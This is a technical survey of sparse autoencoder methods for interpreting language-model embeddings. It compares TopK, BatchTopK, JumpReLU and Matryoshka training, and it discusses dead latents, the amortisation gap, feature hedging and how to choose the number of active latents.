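TopK is the only one of these variants that enforces a strict bound on every input. Researchers directly set k, the maximum number of active latents, and the method doesn't shrink the values it keeps. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave a smaller reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0, and that its advantage grew with the number of latents. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

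TopK keeps the largest values, not the largest magnitudes, but a kept value can still in principle be negative. Mendoza-Smith found that this almost never happened in trained autoencoders. Gao and colleagues ruled out negative values by also applying ReLU, which made no visible difference to training.

The drawback of TopK is that a comma and a dense technical term get the same number of latents. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to limit the average. They also found that the autoencoder adapts to the k it trained with. Allowing slightly more active latents afterwards reduced the error, but allowing many more increased it. Training on two values at once, with the error at 4k given an eighth of the weight, fixed this at a small cost in accuracy at k itself. (Choosing a k that doesn't match the data causes separate problems.)

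### Dead latents

In a large autoencoder, many latents stop responding to any input. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it hasn't been active on any of the last 10 million or so tokens. The mechanism that makes the codes sparse also causes latents to die. When a latent's coefficient is zero, a small change to its atom or encoder weights doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training gives it no signal to improve. A latent that is zero on every input can therefore stay that way indefinitely.

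Larger autoencoders can have a larger share of dead latents. In the ones that Templeton and colleagues trained, the share was about 2% with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million, so the largest had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no steps to prevent it.

One remedy is to replace dead latents with new random directions from time to time. Gao and colleagues used two others. They started training with W equal to the transpose of A, so that each latent initially responds to its own atom. They also added an auxiliary loss, which works in three steps:

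1. Compute the error e = v − v̂ that the active latents leave.
2. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations and use them to build an approximation ê of that error.
3. Add a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss.

Dead latents are then trained to represent what the working ones miss. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead at the end of training. The comparison with the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet isn't controlled, since the models and training data differ, but the difference is large enough that the measures probably explain most of it.

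The auxiliary loss doesn't always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), autoencoders trained with it on artificial data had more dead latents when L0 was as low as 15. Many of these latents did fire occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. The increase was largest for Matryoshka autoencoders, and a version of the loss adapted to them reduced it.

### BatchTopK

BatchTopK keeps TopK's simplicity but lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. It pools the pre-activations of a whole batch of B embeddings and keeps the Bk largest. *VFUSE* (2026) writes the rule as a threshold on each pre-activation u:

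σ(u) = u if u ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is the Bk-th largest value in the batch.

If two embeddings have pre-activations (2, 1.5, 1.2) and (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and k = 1, TopK keeps 2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values across both embeddings, 2 and 1.5, so the first embedding gets two latents and the second gets none. The average is still one latent per embedding, but BatchTopK doesn't limit each embedding to one.

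The example also shows that with BatchTopK, an embedding's code depends on the other embeddings in its batch. The second embedding would have kept its 0.9 if the others had had weaker activations. The usual way to avoid this is to fix a threshold after training and apply it to every embedding. The average number of active features can then drift from k, though in practice it often stays close. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of image embeddings, autoencoders with targets of 16 and 32 had averages of 16.04 and 32.12.

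### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold θ, which it learns during training:

σ(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise.

In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 1.8 for each latent gives the exact code. The threshold determines whether a latent is active, and the pre-activation alone sets its strength, so removing small values doesn't require shrinking large ones. JumpReLU also codes each embedding independently of the rest of the batch.

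Thresholds don't limit the number of active latents by themselves, so training has to add a penalty. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a penalty on L0 itself:

‖v − v̂‖² + λL0(z).

Penalizing L0 directly avoids the shrinkage of the L1 penalty, but it is hard to train with. If a pre-activation is 2 and its threshold is 1.8, moving the threshold to 1.81 doesn't change L0. L0 changes only when the threshold crosses 2, where it jumps by one. The slope of L0 with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the threshold.

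Averaging over many inputs solves this. As a latent's threshold rises, the share of inputs on which the latent is active falls smoothly, at a rate that depends on how many pre-activations lie close to the threshold. A straight-through estimator approximates this rate from the pre-activations inside a narrow window around the threshold θ. If the window is too narrow, few pre-activations fall inside and the estimate is noisy, but if it is too wide, the estimate is biased. McDougall and colleagues set the width to 0.001, after scaling the embeddings to an average squared length of 1.

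They also replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that grows with the square of the difference between L0 and a target, so that researchers can set a target, such as 50 active latents, without searching for the right λ. They added a further penalty on latents that are active very often. When this penalty was strong, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Matryoshka training

Larger dictionaries tend to divide general features into specific ones. Researchers call it absorption when a "sport" latent stops responding to tennis because a separate tennis latent already covers it, leaving the "sport" latent with unexplained exceptions.

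Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep the general latents intact. It divides the dictionary into nested parts that contain the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to all m. Each part has to reconstruct the embedding by itself:

w₁‖v − v̂₁‖² + w₂‖v − v̂₂‖² + … + wₚ‖v − v̂ₚ‖².

The reconstruction v̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ latents, and the weights wᵢ set how much each part counts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used four parts. For a dictionary of 4,096 latents, they would contain the first 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The first 512 have to reconstruct the input without a later tennis latent, so training favors having them cover sport in general.

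Matryoshka training changes the order of the dictionary but not how many latents are active, so it needs another method to make the codes sparse, most often BatchTopK. It also produces more dead latents and requires researchers to choose the sizes and weights of the dictionary's parts. It is still unclear whether Matryoshka training solves the problem of divided features, and McDougall and colleagues list this among the open questions.

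### Which variants are in use

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. All the autoencoders combine JumpReLU with the squared L0 penalty and Matryoshka training. They cover every layer of each model, with about 16,000 to 1 million latents and L0 targets from 10 to 150. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama 3.1 8B, as also using JumpReLU.

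Researchers who train their own autoencoders often choose BatchTopK, with or without Matryoshka training. *CFM* (2026) used BatchTopK with Matryoshka training to decompose image patches in CLIP's 512-dimensional space into 8,192 latents, with an average of 12 active per patch. *Mind the Tail* applied Matryoshka training to ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders. ReLU with an L1 penalty still appears in such comparisons, mostly as a baseline.

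### What one pass cannot do

The encoder in each of these variants multiplies the embedding by a matrix, adds an offset and applies σ, and only the choice of σ differs. The resulting code can be worse than the best sparse code for that embedding, and the difference is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that this gap can't be zero in general.

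They prove that, under three conditions, no encoder of this form recovers every code exactly. First, the codes have at most k non-zero entries, where k is at least 2, and every such code can occur. Second, the m atoms lie in a space of d dimensions, with d smaller than m but at least k·log(m/k). Third, the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property. The last two conditions are meant to ensure that a good solver could recover every code, so any failure is due to the encoder.

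Applying ReLU to the dot products can give the wrong code even when the correct code is unique. In a dictionary of three unit atoms in the plane at 120° to one another, non-negative codes with up to two active atoms are unique, and ReLU recovers them when only one atom is active. If a₁ and a₂ are both active at strength 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so ReLU gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) because each active atom lowers the other's dot product. If their strengths are 1 and 0.2, the dot products are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, so a₂ is missing from the code.

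A different encoder matrix could fix some of these cases, but not all of them. To see why, suppose an encoder recovers every code:

1. When only a₁ is active, at strength 1, the pre-activation of latent 1 must be 1.
2. When a₁ and a₂ are both active at strength 1, it must still be 1.
3. The encoder is linear up to this point, so a₂ must contribute exactly 0 to latent 1.
4. The same holds for every pair, so each atom affects only its own latent.

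The m atoms would then produce m linearly independent lists of pre-activations. But the embeddings have only d dimensions, so multiplying them by a matrix can produce at most d linearly independent lists. Since m is greater than d, no such encoder exists. In the example, the pre-activations all lie in one plane, but the four codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) don't.

The theorem requires k to be at least 2 because steps 2 and 3 need two atoms to be active together. The proof is for ReLU, but the argument also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, because they too leave the values of active latents unchanged.

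The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, and it doesn't give the size of the gap. In the earlier example of 131,072 random atoms with 32 active at equal strength, simple dot products and a threshold almost always identified the right atoms, with small errors in their strengths. O'Neill and colleagues similarly note that older results in which one-pass encoders succeed assume random codes and encoder weights that start close to the true dictionary.

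An encoder with several layers avoids the limit because it can correct its first estimate. LISTA, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010, turns each pass of ISTA into a layer with learned weights. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 to 20 such layers match the quality of more than 100 passes of FISTA. Encoders based on matching pursuit also correct their estimates, by subtracting each chosen atom before selecting the next.

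### Sixteen sources in eight dimensions

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial data in 8 dimensions from 16 sources, 3 of which were active at a time. They compared a sparse autoencoder, an autoencoder whose encoder had an extra hidden layer, and sparse coding, which solves for every code separately. They also tested a hybrid that takes the autoencoder's dictionary and solves for the codes. They scored each method by matching its latents to the true sources and averaging the correlations.

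They ran three versions of the test:

- **Known codes.** The encoders trained directly on the correct answers. The encoder with the widest hidden layer reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the standard one.
- **Known dictionary.** The encoder with a hidden layer again did almost 10% better than the standard one. Solving for each code did best.
- **Neither known.** Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other three methods, which were close together.

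The first version is the clearest evidence for the theorem, because the standard encoder fell short even when trained on the true codes. The gap was slightly larger with 200 dimensions and 1,000 sources, 20 of them active at a time.

Sparse coding's lead in the third version is harder to interpret. The paper describes the coefficients as draws from a standard normal distribution, so about half would be negative. Sparse coding can output negative coefficients but a ReLU encoder can't, which may explain part of the difference. The problem was also hard. It had 8 dimensions, but recovery began to work for Barin-Pacela and colleagues at d = 2k·ln(m/k), which would be about 10 here.

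O'Neill and colleagues also trained a standard autoencoder, an autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder, and sparse coding on embeddings from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. A language model described 500 latents from each method, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict where the latents would be active. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder and 0.83 for the one with a hidden layer, at a similar L0. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, though the researchers say they hadn't optimised it for data of this size. So a more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily make latents harder to interpret, a concern that had been one reason for keeping encoders simple.

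### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether autoencoders can handle combinations of concepts missing from their training data. An encoder trained only on texts where "tennis" appears with "London" might learn to treat signs of London as signs of tennis. It would then fail on a text about tennis in Paris.

They built this situation with artificial data. Whenever the first concept was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. The task was to tell from the code whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5.

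With the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the task at every size tested, up to 10,000 concepts, so the new combinations don't make the problem unsolvable. When the dictionary was learned by alternating optimisation, FISTA reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the embeddings themselves. Sparse autoencoder codes had no consistent advantage over that classifier.

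With 100 concepts, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples only slightly raised the correlation between the true codes and those of the ReLU and TopK autoencoders. For the JumpReLU autoencoder, the correlation fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

The researchers then tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. For each trained autoencoder, they kept the dictionary and computed codes in three ways: with the autoencoder's own encoder, with FISTA starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's code. All three methods usually gave correlations of about 0.15 to 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which learned its own atoms, reached 0.75 to 0.95 when the number of concepts was small.

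Replacing the encoder with FISTA did not fix the main problem, which was that the atoms themselves pointed in the wrong directions. An appendix reports that the replacement consistently improved the results, especially on new combinations, so it seems to have helped a little without closing the gap.

TopK was an exception in the smallest tests. With 100 concepts, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes were about as good as those from classical dictionary learning. This is inconsistent with the paper's test of training set size, where TopK did much worse, also with 100 concepts. The classical method reached a correlation of 0.94 in about 5 rounds of updates when it started from TopK's dictionary, compared with about 50 when it started from random atoms.

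With 5,000 concepts, every method failed. The atoms from classical dictionary learning had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, no better than those from the autoencoders. But these tests used 5,000 training examples with 10 active concepts each, so each concept was active in about ten examples on average. Real autoencoders train on hundreds of millions of embeddings. The failure may therefore come partly from a shortage of data, and it doesn't show that dictionaries of this size are impossible to learn.

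For real embeddings the true dictionary is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers worked on the codes. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, classical dictionary learning outperformed a TopK autoencoder on all eight text datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points and by about 1.2 on average. The smallest gain, on news articles, is within the margin of error. None of these datasets holds back particular combinations of concepts, so the results support the general ranking of the methods but don't test the failure seen in the artificial data.

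### The encoder or the dictionary

In both papers, which David Klindt co-authored, sparse autoencoders recover codes less accurately than methods that solve for each code separately, but the explanations differ. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap to the one-pass encoder, and their theorem applies even when the dictionary is perfect. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a better solver barely helped once the dictionary's atoms were wrong, so they attribute the gap to the dictionary.

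The experiments are easier to reconcile, because the encoder seems to become the limiting factor only when the dictionary is good. When O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true dictionary, solving for each code worked clearly better than using the encoder. When the autoencoder had learned the dictionary, the two methods gave about the same result, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found.

A weak encoder may also contribute to the bad dictionary. Training adjusts the atoms to fit the encoder's codes, so errors in the codes can pull the atoms in the wrong directions. In the test with 16 sources, adding a hidden layer to the encoder while keeping the same decoder improved the match between learned and true atoms by about 10%. If this also holds for language models, a better solver should help more during training than afterwards.

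## Choosing the number of active components

Every sparse autoencoder needs a target for L0, which researchers either set directly as k or reach through a penalty. Some treat this number as a free setting that depends on the purpose, because a larger k makes codes more accurate but longer. Others hold that embeddings contain some number of features on average, and that training with a k that doesn't match it produces the wrong atoms.

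The first view is still common. For example, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) calls sparsity "a design choice" and reports training on satellite embeddings with k = 8, 16 and 32. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the main case for the second view.

### How to read the trade-off plot

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting explained variance or reconstruction error against L0. Each trained autoencoder is a point, and each variant forms a curve. A variant counts as better if it reconstructs more accurately at the same L0.

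Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. Plotting error against L0 became the standard alternative because both are easy to compute for any autoencoder. Comparisons between autoencoders have to hold L0 fixed because using more latents almost always reduces the error.

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports typical results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. It also reports absorption scores, for which lower is better.

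| k | TopK: explained variance | TopK: absorption | Matryoshka: explained variance | Matryoshka: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.255 | 0.818 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.275 | 0.845 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.159 | 0.869 | 0.015 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.060 | 0.892 | 0.004 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.048 | 0.914 | 0.110 |

Each doubling of k raises TopK's explained variance by 0.02 to 0.03, and there is no point at which extra latents stop helping. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports a smooth curve with no "knee". It treats this as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition, but adds that confirming this would take many more experiments.

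The table also shows a weakness of the plot. TopK has higher explained variance at every k, but Matryoshka has much less absorption up to k = 160. Similarly, in *SynthSAEBench*, autoencoders based on matching pursuit reconstructed artificial data best, while Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on feature quality. Someone who holds the first view can accept these results and add more measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results are harder to reconcile with that view, because in their experiments the correct dictionary ranks below an incorrect one on the plot.

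### When the true dictionary scores worse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial embeddings from 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. Some features were more common than others, their occurrences were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were active in each embedding. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on these embeddings with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18.

At L0 = 11, the autoencoder recovered the true features. At 18, it still had many correct latents, but others were mixtures. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst.

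An autoencoder built from the true features and limited to five active atoms (L0 = 5) had a mean squared error of 4.88 on 100,000 samples, compared with 2.73 for the autoencoder that had learned mixtures. A typical input has 11 active features, so five correct atoms leave out about six. Mixed atoms can include part of what is missing.

The trained autoencoder also had the smaller error at other settings below 11. A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse on a trade-off plot over that range.

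### Feature hedging

This kind of mixing is called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) first described it in autoencoders with too few latents. A small k has a similar effect, because a feature is left out of the code for an input when its latent is not among the k selected.

Suppose 40% of texts are about tennis alone, 40% are about tennis in London, and the rest are about neither. Each feature has strength 1, the two directions are perpendicular, and a code can use only one atom. With the true dictionary, the code for a text about tennis in London drops one of the two features, so the average squared error is 0.4. If we replace the tennis atom with a 60-to-40 mix of the tennis and London directions, the error falls to 0.15.

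Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use these numbers in a proof that keeps the other atom fixed at "London". If we let that atom change too, a dictionary with one atom for "tennis" and another for "tennis plus London" can reconstruct every text perfectly with one active latent, but it has no atom for London alone.

Mixing can also be negative. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, of which two were active on average. They started training from the true dictionary but set L0 to 1.8. When the first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, the other four atoms each picked up a positive amount of it. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative amount, and when it was zero, they stayed correct. A latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

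The reason for the negative amounts is the decoder's offset b, which it adds to every reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single latent on two features, f₁ and f₂. The latent mainly represented f₁, so f₂ had no latent of its own. If the latent is active exactly when f₁ is, least squares gives the best way to account for f₂. The offset should contain as much of f₂ as there is on average when f₁ is absent, and the atom should contain the difference when f₁ is present:

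| Relation between the features | How often f₂ occurs with f₁ | How often f₂ occurs without f₁ | f₂ in the offset | f₂ in the atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained autoencoders followed this pattern. When the features were independent, the latent was correct and the offset contained 0.2 of f₂. When f₂ occurred only with f₁, the atom contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁. This was slightly more than in the table because the encoder also responded to f₂. A strong L1 penalty could prevent the mixing when the features were positively correlated. It could not do so in the last case or when f₂ occurred only with f₁, because in those cases the mixing doesn't make the latent active more often.

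Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the new latents. If the old atoms contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old atoms should shift along the new ones. They subtracted the shift along 64 random directions to allow for noise. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still present with 65,536. Varying L0 between 5 and 200 made much less difference.

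That seems to weaken the case against a small k. But the test covers only features that had no latent, and a small k also mixes features that do have one. The range from 5 to 200 may also lie almost entirely below the best value of k.

Hedging also makes Matryoshka training a compromise. It reduces absorption, but its first few latents act as a very narrow autoencoder, which hedges more.

### What the theorem adds

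The experiments don't show whether a better training procedure could find the true atoms at a small k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that training would move away from the true atoms even if it started there, assuming a TopK autoencoder with perpendicular features, no offsets, and an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder.

Suppose that on some inputs latent i is active while feature j is present but not selected. Turning atom i of the true dictionary by a small amount ε toward feature j lowers the squared error on those inputs by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the error rises by at most an amount proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the total error therefore falls, so the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

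The condition holds whenever some input has more than k active features. For TopK, this can happen even when k equals the average number of active features, because some inputs have more than the average. So the theorem explains why a small k causes mixing, but it doesn't show that the average is the correct value. The evidence for that comes from the experiments with BatchTopK, which lets the number of active components vary between inputs.

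The theorem also doesn't explain negative mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that mixing becomes negative when features are negatively correlated, but the proof always gives positive mixing because mᵢ and mⱼ are both positive. The autoencoders in their experiments had offsets, which probably account for the difference.

### Why too low is worse than too high

When k is too low, corrupting the correct atoms can reduce the training loss. This incentive is absent when k is too high, because the true dictionary can already represent every active feature. The experiment with 50 features is consistent with this: many latents remained intact at L0 = 18, but none did at L0 = 5.

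Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. When they started at 20 and gradually lowered it to the correct 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. A low starting value seems to lead to a local minimum that later training can't easily leave.

### The average cosine between atoms

With real embeddings, there are no true features to compare with. But if many atoms contain some of the same feature, they should also point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms:

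c = 2/(m(m − 1)) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j.

Coherence is the largest of these values, and c is their mean. If two atoms contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of a common feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ. In the experiment with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum was still close to the true L0 when the features were in a 40-dimensional space, where they couldn't all be perpendicular.

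They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each. In both models, c rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. They compared this elbow with results from sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a labelled property from only a few latents. Across more than 100 tasks, the probing scores peaked near the elbow.

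By this measure, most public autoencoders are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but most of the open-source autoencoders they checked, across various models, had an L0 below 100. The highest target L0 in Gemma Scope 2 is 150, though it covers different models, which may have a different elbow.

Using the elbow of the curve to choose L0 has several weaknesses. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range above the elbow, so it can rule out low values but can't identify a precise optimum. The match with probing is also imperfect, especially at high L0. Finding the elbow requires training a separate autoencoder for each value of L0. A method that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

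Another problem is that a lower c is better only if the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a model gives related features similar directions, a correct dictionary will have some high cosines.

There may also be no single correct value. In artificial data, each feature is either on or off, so the number of active features is well defined, but the coefficients of a real embedding may shrink gradually, leaving no true k. The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common.

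The smooth trade-off curves don't settle whether k has one correct value, because mixing reduces the error when k is too small and so could hide a knee at that value. On balance, the evidence for a lower limit on k is good, but the evidence for one correct value comes mainly from artificial data.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose the autoencoder whose codes take the fewest bits to send. Each active latent requires B bits for its coefficient and log₂ m bits to identify it among m latents, so a code takes at most about

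L0 · (B + log₂ m) bits.

For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, L0 = 65 and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the embedding's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it appears to multiply the two terms in the formula instead of adding them, which would give about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the comparison favours it because it reproduces only 93% of the variance.

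To find the best settings, Ayonrinde and colleagues use five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error.
2. Train autoencoders of different sizes and L0 that reach it.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Compute the average number of bits each autoencoder needs.
5. Keep the one that needs the fewest.

On images of handwritten digits, narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width and L0 gave the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

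The result is appealing, but the method has limited use for choosing k. It compares autoencoders with the same error, but changing k at a fixed dictionary size changes the error. The user must also choose an acceptable error, which is as much a free parameter as k.

### A different k for each input

Some methods choose k separately for each input, so that complex inputs can use more latents than simple ones. For *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10. They trained a linear probe to predict the rating from a model's embedding of the last token, then converted the prediction into a k between 20 and 320. At the same average sparsity, their autoencoder gave more accurate reconstructions than fixed-k autoencoders. But the researchers chose the range of k by hand, and a text that a language model rates as complex doesn't necessarily have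 more active features.

In SoftSAE, a small network learns to predict k from the embedding, without any ratings of how complex the inputs are. The network assigned low k to images of a single object on a plain background and high k to images with text or several objects. A penalty keeps the average k near a target that the researchers set, so SoftSAE varies k between inputs but doesn't determine what the average should be. At k = 80, SoftSAE's absorption score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.093, lower than TopK's but well above Matryoshka's.

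Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to avoid setting a target number of active components. If the atoms were perpendicular, a code would have the same Euclidean length as its embedding. Their method, top-AFA, therefore activates latents from the largest down until the two lengths match. They report reconstructions about as accurate as those of TopK.

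For atoms that aren't perpendicular, the squared lengths provably differ by at most μ(m − 1) times the squared length of the code, where μ is the coherence and m is the number of atoms. This bound is too loose to be useful because, for 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, μ(m − 1) is at least 316 by the Welch bound. In tests for *ClasSAE* (2026), top-AFA used an average of 1,184 latents, while the target for the other methods was about 380. Top-AFA may remove the need to choose k, but there is little evidence that it selects a good number of latents.

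### Measuring sparsity directly

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to estimate the number of active features from the embeddings. They first learned a dictionary and codes with an L1 penalty. Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated the true number on artificial data, so they also divided the sum of the coefficients by the largest one. For example, ten equal coefficients give 10, while one coefficient of 1 and nine of 0.1 give 1.9. Their preferred measure adds a term for reconstruction error.

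On artificial data, both measures were accurate up to about 20 active features and then levelled off. The token embeddings of several small language models scored within that range and far below random Gaussian vectors, which supports the idea that the embeddings are sparse. In four small BERT models, the first and last layers were the sparsest, so the same k may not suit every layer.

These measures can't be used to check the estimate of 200 for Gemma 2 2B, because they would level off well below that number. They also give weak features less weight than L0 does, so their values may differ from L0 even for the same embeddings.

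### A procedure for choosing k

The decoder cosine and sparse probing are the most useful guides for a fixed dictionary size. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the layer, the training data and the number of latents, since the best k can depend on all three.
2. Train autoencoders at widely spaced values of L0, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with more than one random seed.
3. Plot the average cosine between atoms against L0 and find the elbow, just above the point where the cosine starts to rise sharply as L0 falls.
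4. If labelled data are available, check whether sparse probing peaks in the same region.
5. If the result is unclear, choose a value above the elbow, and start training with a higher L0 that decreases to the target.

Someone who needs a short explanation can still train at this k and read only the largest coefficients instead of training with a small k.

The clearest sign that k is too low is that raising L0 lowers the average cosine and improves probing. High absorption and splitting, in which several latents divide one feature between them, are also signs. If probing gets worse as L0 rises, k is probably too high. High L0 harms BatchTopK autoencoders more than JumpReLU ones, whose average cosine and probing scores worsened less on Gemma 2 2B.

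Another way to check the number of active components is to look at the dot products between atoms and ordinary embeddings. With BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most were close to zero at L0 = 200, but they spread widely above and below zero at L0 = 10 and L0 = 2,000. At L0 = 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had values above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK can't correct this because it uses one threshold for all latents, but JumpReLU might, since it has a separate threshold for each.

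## Testing whether the recovered directions are the true ones

A dictionary can reconstruct embeddings well and still have the wrong atoms. Suppose there are two features in two dimensions and a code can use two atoms. Any two linearly independent directions then reconstruct every embedding exactly, whatever the features are. In practice, codes use far fewer atoms than there are dimensions, which rules out many wrong dictionaries but not all. When k, the limit on active atoms, is too small, a wrong dictionary can even have a lower reconstruction error than the true one.

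### The measures

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error ‖v − v̂‖² to the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can compare the latents with them directly. To compute matched cosine, they pair true directions with atoms and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. Some versions take the closest atom for each direction, so one atom can count for two features, while stricter versions pair them one to one. The F1 of firing measures how well each latent detects its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent is active. F1 equals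 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

For language models, researchers rely on indirect measures. An automated interpretability score measures how well one language model can use another model's description of a latent to predict which texts activate that latent. Guessing typically scores 0.5. Sparse probing picks the one or few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a labelled property, and trains a classifier on those latents alone.

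In causal editing, researchers change latents and check the effect on the model's output. In the RAVEL test, for example, they copy latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people in Paris speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

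In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each artificial embedding. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They counted a direction as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random atoms would reach only about 0.34.

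When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although their explained variance was about 0.67.

By the earlier formula d = 2k·ln(m/k), finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, but the embeddings had only half that many. TopK still succeeded, so the data were enough to identify the directions, and the other three probably failed because of how they train. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

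In a second version, some features were active in about 6% of embeddings and others in only three per million. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four autoencoders, so it did not reflect how many features each one recovered. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Counting features overstates the loss for typical inputs. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK therefore found most of the atoms needed to describe an ordinary embedding, but someone looking for a rare feature would probably not find it.

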